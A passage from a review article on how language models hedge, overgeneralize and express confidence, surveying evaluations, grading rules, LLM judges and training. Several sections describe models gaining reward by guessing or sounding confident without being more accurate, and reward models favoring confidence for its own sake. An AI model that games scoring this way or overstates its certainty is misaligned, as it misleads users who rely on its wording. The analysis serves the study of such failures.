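So a model that hedges almost everything scores poorly on F1@K, but the metric also gives no credit for a well-placed hedge. If the model had hedged three true claims that it had good reason to doubt, its score would have fallen from 1 to 0.82.

### How a lost word changes the verdict

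An evaluation may change a claim before checking it. One example in Metropolitansky and Larson's instructions to Claimify drops "frequently" from "AI is frequently discussed in the context of its limitations". Another, about trade relations that have "mostly suffered", keeps "mostly". A model that learns from both examples has no clear rule for whether to keep "usually".

Metropolitansky and Larson test whether each extracted claim follows from the original text, but this catches only some dropped qualifiers. The test should catch a missing "may", because "the drug helps people" doesn't follow from "the drug may help people". It doesn't catch a missing "frequently", because "AI is discussed" follows from "AI is frequently discussed". The high percentages in the table are therefore good evidence that the programs rarely make claims stronger, but not that they keep frequency words.

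The table below shows what could happen to the sentence about mice.

| Claim that reaches the verdict | What went missing | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| In mice, the drug usually shrinks tumors | Nothing | Supported |
| The drug shrinks tumors in mice | "Usually" | Supported, but perhaps also if only 10 of 50 tumors had shrunk |
| The drug usually shrinks tumors | "In mice" | Depends on whether the checker accepts evidence from mice |
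| The drug helps people with lung cancer | "May" | Not supported |
| No claim | The whole second half | None |

Dropping "may" from a claim makes the model look worse than it is, because the checker marks it down for a claim it never made. Dropping "usually" can instead make the model look better. If a model wrote that a drug "usually" shrinks tumors in mice when only 10 of 50 tumors had shrunk, a checker that saw only "the drug shrinks tumors in mice" could easily miss the exaggeration.

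Omitting "in mice" can change the verdict in either direction. Metropolitansky and Larson give a similar example, in which podcast guest John Smith argues for government regulation of electric vehicles. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may find that he opposes regulating AI, and the checker may wrongly reject the original claim.

One evaluation measured how often adding missing context to a claim changes its verdict. For each claim, a model wrote a second version with as much of the missing context as possible. The same model then searched for evidence about each version separately, using five Google queries and the top three results for each. Of Claimify's claims, 6.5% were supported only without the added context and 5.0% only with it, so the verdict changed for 11.5%. For SAFE's claims, the total was 12.5%.

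Some of these changes are less worrying because the checker had to reject a claim if any part of it lacked support, and a longer claim has more parts. The added context also included many other kinds of detail, so the figures don't show how often a missing qualifier such as "in mice" changed the verdict. Still, a change in about one verdict in nine is large when a developer is comparing two models whose scores differ by a few points.

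The method can also miss details that a claim has lost. The claim about drums came from a sentence about playing them "with bare hands or sticks". The model's fuller version added the names of six kinds of drum but didn't restore "or sticks". Metropolitansky and Larson list this case as an error because most of those names were not in the text, but they don't mention the omission.

### Grading short answers

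Tests with short answers avoid the problem of splitting, but they still need a rule for hedges. TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, contains questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I don't know" is truthful. A separate score measures whether the answer is informative, because otherwise a model could get full marks without answering any of the questions.

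SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of short factual questions, each with a single right answer. Under its grading instructions, the grader marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, and disregards hedging. "I think it was 1961, but I'm not sure" is marked correct if the year was 1961 and incorrect otherwise. Hedging therefore doesn't affect a model's score, whether the model hedges only the answers it is unsure of or all of them.

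One way to summarize such results is an F1 score, which combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it attempts. If it attempts *A* of *N* questions and gets *c* right, the score is

$$F = \frac{2c}{N + A}$$

If the model attempts one more question, with probability *p* of being right, it adds an average of 2*p* to the numerator of *F* and 1 to the denominator. This raises the expected score whenever *p* is greater than *F*/2, so a model with a score of 0.6 gains on average by guessing whenever it is more than 30% sure. In their 2026 paper on hallucinations, Yona and colleagues plotted results from SimpleQA Verified, a later version of the test, and found that most leading models rarely declined to answer.

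### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Many tests score a wrong answer the same as no answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a major reason models still state falsehoods confidently. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a model that is 25% sure of its answer scores 0.25 points on average by guessing and 0 by admitting that it doesn't know. Abstaining never scores better on average than guessing, however unsure the model is.

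Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 60 correctly and are 25% confident in their best guess on each of the other 40. The first answers "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets about 10 of them right and scores about 70, so a leaderboard would rank it higher even though it gave about 30 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but they suspect that an admission of ignorance could score lower on it than a passable answer containing a falsehood. They conclude that adding more tests for hallucination won't help much while the main tests reward guessing.

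They propose to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions for each question and to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that is right with probability *q* then expects

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering, which is above zero exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain, while one that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer. Of the two models above, the one that admits ignorance still scores 60, but the one that guesses falls to 70 − 30 × 3 = −20.

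Some school examinations already use such penalties. Announcing the threshold spares a test designer from having to decide how bad an error is in every possible use. The designer can instead vary the threshold and see whether the model becomes more cautious as the penalty for errors increases.

The argument about scores is hard to dispute. It is less certain how much of models' overconfidence comes from these tests, because that depends on how much developers train models to do well on them. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers do train for the tests, but they don't measure how much this contributes to overconfidence.

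Their proposal also doesn't address hedging, though they acknowledge that a model can express doubt by hedging, omitting details or asking a question, and that answers aren't always "correct", "incorrect" or "I don't know". In their birthday example, "sometime in autumn" is true and informative, but a right-or-wrong grader who wants the exact date gives it no credit. General claims have the same problem. If a drug makes 31% of patients drowsy, "it sometimes causes drowsiness" is better than "it often causes drowsiness", and both are better than a confident "it never does", but a grader that penalizes wrong answers can't rank the three until someone decides which ones are wrong.

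### Do model judges mark down hedged answers?

Hedging may affect a judge's grades even if the grading rules ignore it. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five language models commonly used as judges in research. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and an answer to grade. The researchers took 2,000 graded answers from an existing collection and used GPT-4o to add hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" without changing the content. They chose the hedges from the 20 that models used most often.

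The table shows how often each judge accepted GPT-4 answers that people had marked correct, and how often it rejected those they had marked incorrect.

| Judge | Accepts correct answers: plain | Accepts correct answers: hedged | Rejects wrong answers: plain | Rejects wrong answers: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
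| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

Four of the five judges accepted fewer correct answers and rejected more wrong ones when the answers contained a hedge, so they seem to treat a hedge as evidence that an answer is wrong. The judges had the right answer in front of them and didn't need that evidence, though it might be useful to someone who couldn't check. People who graded a sample of 100 answers agreed with the official verdict 87.3% of the time without hedges and 87.0% with them.

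A model that is 60% sure of its answer can expect GPT-4o to accept the plain version with a probability of

$$0.6 \times 0.927 + 0.4 \times (1 - 0.821) \approx 0.63$$

and the hedged version with a probability of

$$0.6 \times 0.737 + 0.4 \times (1 - 0.886) \approx 0.49$$

An honest "I think" would therefore cost it 14 percentage points, although the rules say that only correctness counts.

The effect was larger when a judge chose between two models' answers. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the stronger model won 58.6% of comparisons when neither answer contained a hedge, but only 22.8% when the researchers added hedges to its answers. This result is harder to interpret as a bias, because a needless hedge makes an answer worse. One test question is how many milliseconds are in five seconds, and a user would be right to prefer an answer without a hedge. The researchers added hedges regardless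 of how sure the original model had been, so the experiment can't show how judges treat justified hedges.

Some of the phrases are closer to refusals than to hedges. A judge might understandably mark down an answer that begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", even if the right name follows. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. GPT-4-turbo showed no bias against correct hedged answers. Anyone who uses a model as a judge can run the same check by having it grade the same answers with and without hedges.

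### Checking models against behavior documents

Hedging can also be evaluated against a developer's published rules. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models against such documents, including OpenAI's Model Spec, under which models should express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. They divided OpenAI's document into 46 statements and generated 20 prompts for each. A model then judged whether each response followed the statement.

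This method can show whether a model hedges when a prompt seems to call for it, but not whether the hedge is warranted. The judge gets only one response, with no data on how often the model would repeat the answer or how often such answers are right. A model that had learned to add "I'm not certain" to every medical answer could therefore do well.

A judge can also take the wording of a rule too literally. Under OpenAI's rule about preventing imminent harm, models should offer generic advice and a disclaimer. Ahmed and colleagues found that judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life. A literal judge might likewise take the Model Spec's advice against stating confidence as a percentage and wrongly apply it to the claim "about 3 in 10 patients felt drowsy".

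### What a test of general claims would need

A test of general claims would first need known proportions, because without them nobody can tell whether "usually" was the right word. A simple way to get them is to invent the subject matter, as Cimpian and colleagues did with animals in their experiments. An evaluator could give a model results for 50 mice treated with an invented drug, or for 50 invented animals called lorches, and ask for a one-sentence summary. The model couldn't rely on memory, and the evaluator would know the exact proportion.

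The test would also have to score scope, so that "the drug shrinks tumors" loses marks if the evidence covers only mice. One way to do this is to compare the scope of each claim with that of its source, as Peters and Chin-Yee did in their study of scientific summaries. Metropolitansky and Larson's method of checking a claim with and without its context could help find the cases where a missing qualification matters most.

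An evaluator needs readers' estimates because a frequency word has no score of its own. The surveys by Wintle, Andreadis, Bocklisch and their colleagues show how to collect these estimates. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues also asked people how widely they thought a scientific conclusion applied. For each of the model's sentences, an evaluator would ask a group of readers what share of mice, or of patients, they think it describes.

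Finally, the test should penalize empty hedging. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use a scoring rule that does this for numerical confidence. The rule, called the Brier score, is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half its answers and 50% of the time on the others. If it states 70% confidence in everything, it is perfectly calibrated, and its average score is

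$$0.7 \times (0.7-1)^2 + 0.3 \times (0.7-0)^2 = 0.21$$

If it states 90% and 50% where they apply, its average score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5^2) = 0.17$$

A model does better if its stated confidence separates the answers it is sure of from those it isn't. The faithful uncertainty measure is less effective at rewarding this separation, since a model can score 0.75 by making every answer sound 50% certain.

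The same idea works for proportions if readers' estimates take the place of the stated confidence. Suppose three invented drugs cause headaches in 5%, 35% and 80% of patients. A model that says "it may cause headaches" about all three leaves readers at about 40% each time, if they take "may" as people usually take "might happen". The average squared gap is

$$\frac{0.35^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.40^2}{3} \approx 0.095$$

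If a model says that patients on different drugs "rarely", "sometimes" and "usually" get headaches, readers estimate the rates at about 10%, 33% and 75%, and the model's average gap is about 0.002. The sentences with "may" are all true, and a checker like Claimify might not examine any of them, but this score shows that readers learn almost nothing from them about how the drugs differ.

None of these tests includes all four parts. Readers' estimates would take the most work to add, because evaluators would have to collect new ones whenever a model used a wording or subject that earlier readers hadn't seen. Having a model predict the estimates would take less work, but ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 both rated generics as applying more widely than laypeople did, so evaluators would first have to check its predictions against real readers' estimates.

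## How do current models generalize and hedge?

Suppose a study concludes that a drug "may have lowered blood pressure in men over 60", and a language model summarizes it. The model could write "the drug may lower blood pressure", which is too broad because it leaves out the limit to men over 60. It could write "the drug lowered blood pressure in men over 60", which keeps the limit but omits the uncertainty. Or it could write "may" in every summary, however strong the evidence, so that readers learn nothing from the hedge.

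A model can avoid one of these failures and still commit another. A summary with "may" restored can still omit that the finding was about men over 60, and a model that never drops a hedge may be adding hedges at random.

### Summaries broader than their source

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models for *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, the largest study of scope. Of these, 4,300 summarized abstracts and 600 summarized full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from four medical journals, including *The Lancet*, and half from *Nature*, *Science* and two journals about human behavior.

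Two experts coded a text as "generalized" if its conclusions contained a generic, a result in the present tense or a recommendation, and as "restricted" otherwise. In one trial, for example, weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients, leaving out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether such claims were broader than the source, not whether they were true.

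Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had generalized conclusions. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries had them, for the models that received all three versions of the request.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
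| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Subtracting the original 20 gives the overgeneralization rates that Peters and Chin-Yee report. For the three worst models, these net rates run from 26% (DeepSeek with a plain request) to 73% (LLaMA 3.3 70B with a request to avoid inaccuracies). DeepSeek's 26% is net because it broadened 29 conclusions and narrowed 3.

Asking for accuracy made generalized conclusions more likely with every model in the table except Claude, and raised the odds of one by a factor of 1.9 overall. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who think of something more after being told not to, but they did not test this. Another possible explanation is that models asked for accuracy write fuller summaries, which are more likely to include a broad sentence, and one such sentence is enough for a summary to be coded as generalized.

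Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, also affected how often models generalized. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at 0, the least random value, than at 0.7. Many chatbot websites don't let users change the temperature.

Newer models mostly did worse. With a plain request, the net rate for Meta's models rose from 31% for LLaMA 2 to 69% for LLaMA 3.3. OpenAI's rose from 14% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 45% for ChatGPT-4o, then fell to 21% for ChatGPT-4.5. The LLaMA comparison is the best controlled, because Peters and Chin-Yee used both models through a programming interface at the same temperature, but used the newer OpenAI models through a website. Claude's summaries were not clearly broader than the abstracts in any version tested, although the net rate rose from −1% for Claude 2 to 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The last tests took place in March 2025,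 so all ten models are now old and the trend may not have continued.

For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. This doesn't make such conclusions 4.85 times as common. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained one, the models' odds and rate would be

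$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times 4.85 \approx 2.08 \qquad \frac{2.08}{1 + 2.08} \approx 0.68$$

or 68%, a little more than twice the experts' rate.

### Does a summary have to be as narrow as its source?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that how broadly a summary should generalize depends on its purpose. Abstracts are deliberately cautious, Grawitch argues, while the discussion sections of the same papers routinely generalize further. Readers expect a summary to do some of that interpretation, so comparing it with an abstract counts ordinary inference as error.

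Peters and Chin-Yee's figures suggest that the models were partly rewriting medical findings in a style that other scientists already use. Only 20 of the medical abstracts had generalized conclusions, compared with 88 of the 100 abstracts from the other journals. Given a plain request, GPT-4 Turbo produced 30 more generalized conclusions than the medical abstracts contained, but only 3 more than the others, where there was little room for an increase. Some of the changes were also slight. DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a sentence about weight-loss surgery but kept the comparison group and the restriction to adults with obesity. In the ratings study by Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, readers saw only a small difference in breadth between past-tense conclusions and generics.

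Abstracts may state a paper's main result more strongly than the discussion does. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly different sections of articles in eight journals stated the main result. The claim was weakest in the discussion in six of the journals and similar across sections in the other two, which cover the humanities and social sciences. The ratings come from one model and measure strength, not scope, and all eight journals belong to one publisher. But if the ratings are right, a model that reproduces an abstract perfectly may still convey more confidence than the full paper supports.

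*The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) offers a more useful test: whether a reader can recover the context that a summary removes. "Dulaglutide improves blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes" does little harm if the next sentence describes the trial. On its own, it is a poor answer to a doctor asking whether the drug is safe to take for years. Purpose can excuse a change of tense, but this doctor needs to know that the trial lasted 26 weeks.

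Grawitch also gave Peters and Chin-Yee's three requests to ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using their own article as the text, and the broadening did not reliably appear. One article is too few to show that newer models have improved, but the result is a reason to repeat the full study with them.

### Which generics do models accept?

A model might write broad summaries because it has low standards for accepting generics. Abassy and colleagues examined those standards in twelve models. Six were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, four were larger, and two were 2026 reasoning models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, which work through a problem before answering. The models rated the 84 generics from Ryu and colleagues' study and 732 from a collection of naturally occurring generics.

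Prevalence and cue validity affected the models' ratings in the same direction as people's. But for the 64 sentences that ascribe a feature to a kind, these two factors explained only 3% to 42% of the variation in each model's ratings, compared with 55% for people. Part of the difference may be noise, since each model rated each sentence only once and the human figures are averages over many raters.

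Models were also more likely to accept generics about properties they rated as characteristic of the kind. This helps explain why most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do. They showed no such preference for striking properties. They recognized that carrying malaria is striking but didn't treat this as a reason to accept "mosquitoes carry malaria". Unlike the people in Leslie's account, they seem to judge "this drug causes liver failure" as they would a sentence about any equally rare side effect. But people may be closer to the models than Leslie thought. Abassy and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hermans and others in which danger affected people's judgments only at intermediate prevalence.

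The best predictor of whether a model accepted a generic was whether it rated the statement as factually accurate. For the naturally occurring generics, adding this rating often doubled the variation explained. This doesn't show that the models know what makes a generic true, because asking whether "ducks lay eggs" is accurate is close to asking whether it is acceptable. The accuracy ratings also depended on how common and how characteristic the property was. The models did distinguish accuracy from acceptability to some extent, since they rejected up to a quarter of the statements they rated as accurate. Such rejections can be reasonable. For example, "Humans are over three years old" is true of nearly everyone but is an odd thing to say about humans.

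In the six small models, Abassy and colleagues also changed the internal activity associated with each rating. When they made a model's activity for a sentence resemble its activity for statements rated more accurate, acceptance rose by up to 1.8 points on a scale from −3 to +3 in five of the models. Doing the same for strikingness changed acceptance by at most 0.07 points. This is evidence that judgments of accuracy influence acceptance, at least in small models.

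Accepting a generic is easier than reasoning with it. Someone who accepts that birds fly shouldn't conclude that all birds do, and shouldn't give up the generic on hearing about penguins. Abassy and colleagues cite Ralethe and Buys (2022) and Allaway and others (2024), who found that models tend to turn generics into universal claims and have trouble with exceptions. People also turn generics into universal claims, as when they accept "all ducks lay eggs". According to Leidinger and others (2024), models respond to exceptions much as people do, but their judgments also often shift when they are given unrelated or even supporting examples, as if hearing that owls fly made someone less sure that birds do. These three studies used models that are now at least two years old.

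### Wording that is too sure

Peters and Chin-Yee noticed that many of the models' broader claims still contained hedges such as "may" and "suggests". Researchers have to measure separately whether models preserve a source's confidence.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models rewrite single sentences, 397 of them scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. The models paraphrased each sentence, and also rewrote the findings as news and the radiology sentences for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each rewrite with the original and labeled which sounded more certain. People often disagree about which sentence sounds more certain, but when 129 people judged a sample of 240 pairs, the model's labels were closer to the consensus than the average person's judgments.

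The five main models changed the level of certainty in 38% to 64% of their paraphrases of scientific findings. In one radiology report, chronic lung disease was a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. The small model Qwen3 8B stated that the disease was the cause.

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but the direction depended on the model and the task. The table shows how the models, including some larger ones, did when rewriting findings as news. The last column is the total rate of change minus the rate of increase.

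| Model | Sounded surer | Sounded less sure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 49% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |

GPT-5.4 weakened twice as many news findings as it strengthened, but when it paraphrased radiology sentences, it made 16% sound more certain and only 3% less certain. The model is neither consistently overconfident nor consistently underconfident, so a developer who corrected for one task could make the other worse.

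By the same measure, human journalists changed the certainty of these findings less often, in 24% of cases in published news stories. The comparison is rough because the journalists had other goals and knew more of the context.

Repeated paraphrasing can make overstatement worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, the result sounded more certain than the original in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase.

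Telling models to preserve meaning, invent nothing and keep the same certainty helped somewhat, reducing the rate of change from 64% to 42% for news and from 51% to 40% for paraphrases. Increases and decreases became about equally common, so checking only the average would hide the changes that remained. Setting the temperature to 0 raised the rate of change by 9% to 20%, although Peters and Chin-Yee had found that it reduced overgeneralization. The two studies used different models and tasks, but a low temperature clearly does not help in every case.

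Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen the claims they already believe. They asked the models about each scientific claim and found no meaningful relation between a model's belief and how it changed the wording. A summary that sounds more certain than its source is therefore not a sign of the model's own confidence, and it misrepresents both the source and the model.

Models' hedging habits may already be affecting scientific writing. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedges such as "may" and "suggest" fell 23% in abstracts about machine learning after language models came into use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words. Scientists' own habits could also explain the drop. Thelwall cites a study which found that hedging in the journal *Science* had been declining since 1997, long before language models were used to write papers.

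### Hedges that carry no information

Choosing the right hedge for a set of numbers is harder than keeping a source's hedges, which is partly a matter of copying. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested language models on this harder task with simulated forecasts. Each forecast was a list of 100 probabilities, like those a flood model might produce over many runs. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The forecasts varied in both likelihood and certainty, and the scenarios ranged from cancer to restaurant recommendations.

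The score, from 0 to 1, measured whether a model used stronger phrases for higher numbers, with a penalty for phrases it never used. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood and always gave the same answer to the same question. The next best, Qwen3 32B, scored 0.78. For certainty, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37, and no other model exceeded 0.40. The models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", regardless of the numbers. Six of the nine models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the result for GPT-5.4 matters most.

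That result is partly a product of the test. The forecasts that were supposed to be least certain, when centered near 45%, had a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{51}} \approx 0.07$$

or 7 percentage points, and the most certain had one of less than 2 points. A sensible forecaster might never call any of these "highly uncertain". But the penalty means that a model using only two of the seven phrases can't score above √(2/7) ≈ 0.53, even if it always puts them in the right order. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues based the score on the spread of the numbers instead, GPT-5.4 reached 0.57. It is fair to conclude that the model's phrases did little to distinguish firm forecasts from shakier ones, but not that it was wrong to avoid extreme phrases.

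The high score for likelihood also needs careful interpretation. GPT-5.4's choices were close to the official meanings of likelihood phrases, including the climate panel's, with an average error of 8 percentage points. But ordinary readers interpret the panel's words quite differently.

A more direct way to find empty hedges is to check whether a model is right more often when it sounds sure. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) did this with 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They showed three models example answers with phrases such as "I think" and "it's definitely" so that they would use such phrases too. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when its wording was strong. The 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1 were about equally accurate whether their wording was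 strong, moderate or weak, so a user could learn little from "definitely" or "I think" about whether an answer was right.

GPT-4o was wrong in 15% of its strongly worded answers, compared with 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller. The researchers had asked all three models, which date from 2024, to express their confidence in words. Models of that period rarely did so unprompted.

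Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, examined where information about a model's confidence gets lost. They gave 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages to 23 versions of openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They compared four measures of confidence: the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter, how often it chose the same letter in ten attempts, the percentage it stated, and the hedge it wrote. To turn hedges into numbers, they asked 7 to 10 native speakers of each language what range of confidence an answer conveyed, covering 560 hedged answers in all.

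The internal probability was the best calibrated, followed by repeated answers, then hedges, then stated percentages. Some percentages and hedges conveyed less than 25% confidence in the chosen answer, which makes no sense because the most likely of four options must have a probability of at least 25%.

Asking for a hedge also made the internal probability less reliable. When a model only had to choose a letter, the probability it gave that letter differed from its accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. When it also had to express its confidence in words, the gap was 28 points. So these models fail to report a good internal estimate, and having to report it also seems to make it worse.

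Multiple-choice questions suit the internal measure, but in a smaller test with open-ended answers, the average gap was 54 points for internal probabilities and 49 for hedges. Neither is much use, since calling every answer 50% likely would give a gap of at most 50 points. These models are small and medium-sized, though, and GPT-5.4 did much better with likelihood words, which suggests that size and training matter a great deal.

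### What readers do with a model's wording

A hedge can also fail because the reader interprets it differently than the developer expects. The native speakers in Terranova and colleagues' study interpreted hedges as wide ranges of confidence, typically spanning 22 to 29 percentage points, and the ranges differed between languages. Italian and Hindi speakers attributed more confidence to the weakest hedges than English speakers did, while Japanese speakers attributed less confidence to the strongest phrases than any other group did. A developer who tuned a model's hedges on English readers and then translated them would convey the wrong level of confidence to many users, even if the model's internal estimates were perfect.

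To study what people do with such phrases, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese, and gave them hard geography questions in that language and in English. Participants saw only the start of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up.

They relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues multiplied these figures by the share of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong. For English and Japanese, this gives

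$$0.6634 \times 0.1126 \approx 0.075 \qquad 0.7891 \times 0.1485 \approx 0.117$$

so a strongly worded answer would lead a user into error about 7% of the time in English and 12% in Japanese. One might have expected Japanese speakers to be safer, because GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, using weak phrases in 59% of its answers. But participants also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, as if they took the hedges for ordinary politeness.

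The percentages are only rough, because the calculation combines people's choices about geography with a model's errors on exam questions. "Overreliance" also seems too strong a word for GPT-4o. Its strongly worded answers were right about 85% of the time, so relying on two thirds of them is not reckless. The same behavior would be a serious mistake with the smaller Llama model, whose strongly worded answers were right only half the time. Participants could not tell which kind of model they were dealing with, because "definitely" appears in answers from both.

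A model that leaves out expressions of confidence altogether can mislead its users just as badly as one that says "definitely". Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely on plain answers, such as "the answer is...", even more than on strongly worded ones, as van Elswyk's account predicts.

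## How can a model be trained to generalize and hedge honestly?

A language model learns in two main stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, partly by showing it good answers and partly by rewarding answers that people like. People can't rate enough answers to supply all the rewards, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the raters' choices. Both stages tend to make a model sound more certain than it should.

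### Why ordinary training favors confident wording

Yona, Geva and Matias observe that pre-training text rarely expresses doubt. An encyclopedia writer has usually looked up a birth year before stating it flatly, but a model that imitates the flat wording may be guessing the year. The evidence that such imitation makes models sound too certain is indirect. *MetaFaith* tested two models without post-training, and they scored 0.45 and 0.47 for faithful uncertainty (the match between a model's wording and the consistency of its answers), close to the 0.5 of a model that always sounds certain. Pre-training text probably also teaches models to generalize broadly, since many scientific papers use generics.

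In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined base models, post-trained models, reward models and raters' choices to find where overconfident wording comes from. They identified training on human feedback as a key contributor, and found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty.

Raters who can't check the facts have good reason to prefer confident answers. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models to express their confidence, 53% of the strongly worded answers were right, compared with 32% of the weakly worded ones. But once a developer rewards a model for producing answers that raters prefer, the model can gain by sounding confident without being right more often.

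Reward models favor confidence for its own sake. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which reward models compared two copies of the same response, one with a high confidence score attached and one with a low score. All the reward models tended to prefer the high score, though some much more than others. Correctness can't explain that preference, since the responses were identical.

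Post-training also seems to damage calibration. Yona, Geva and Matias cite several studies in which pre-trained models were well calibrated and became less so after post-training. However, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* that on multiple-choice questions, rescaling all of a model's scores by one constant repairs the damage. The information about confidence therefore survives post-training, at least for such questions, but the model's wording doesn't convey it.

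*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces part of models' overconfidence to a small group of internal components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is right. Adjusting only ten of them greatly improved calibration. All the models studied had been through post-training, so the result can't show which training stage created the components.

Post-training also helps, because it teaches models to follow a request to hedge. *MetaFaith* tested Tülu 3 at three successive points in its post-training, using the best of several prompts for each set of questions. The model's average score rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.53 to 0.55. Developers therefore have reason to change what post-training rewards rather than do less of it.

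### What a proper scoring rule rewards

Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer and states a confidence of *r*. A developer might naively give it *r* points if the answer is right and 1 − *r* if it is wrong. The model then expects

$$0.6r + 0.4(1-r) = 0.4 + 0.2r$$

points, which is highest when *r* = 1. This rule teaches the model to claim certainty whenever it is more than 50% sure.

A proper scoring rule is one under which no report does better, on average, than the model's true confidence. One such rule gives ln *r* points for a right answer and ln(1 − *r*) for a wrong one. If the true confidence is *q*, the expected score and its slope are

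$$S(r) = q\ln r + (1-q)\ln(1-r) \qquad S'(r) = \frac{q}{r} - \frac{1-q}{1-r}$$

The slope is zero only at *r* = *q*, where the expected score is highest. If a model's confidence is 60%, its expected score is −0.67 if it reports 60%, −0.69 if it reports 50% and −0.98 if it reports 90%.

If the model reports a word instead, the score depends on what readers take the word to mean. The effect is easier to see with the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome, for which lower is better. If readers' interpretations of a word have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the average penalty is

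$$q(1-q) + (m-q)^2 + s^2$$

The model can't reduce the first term by changing its wording. The second is the error in the average reading, and the third is the error added by readers' disagreement. The table applies readings from Kucharski's online quiz to a model that is 60% sure, and assumes readers take "60%" at face value.

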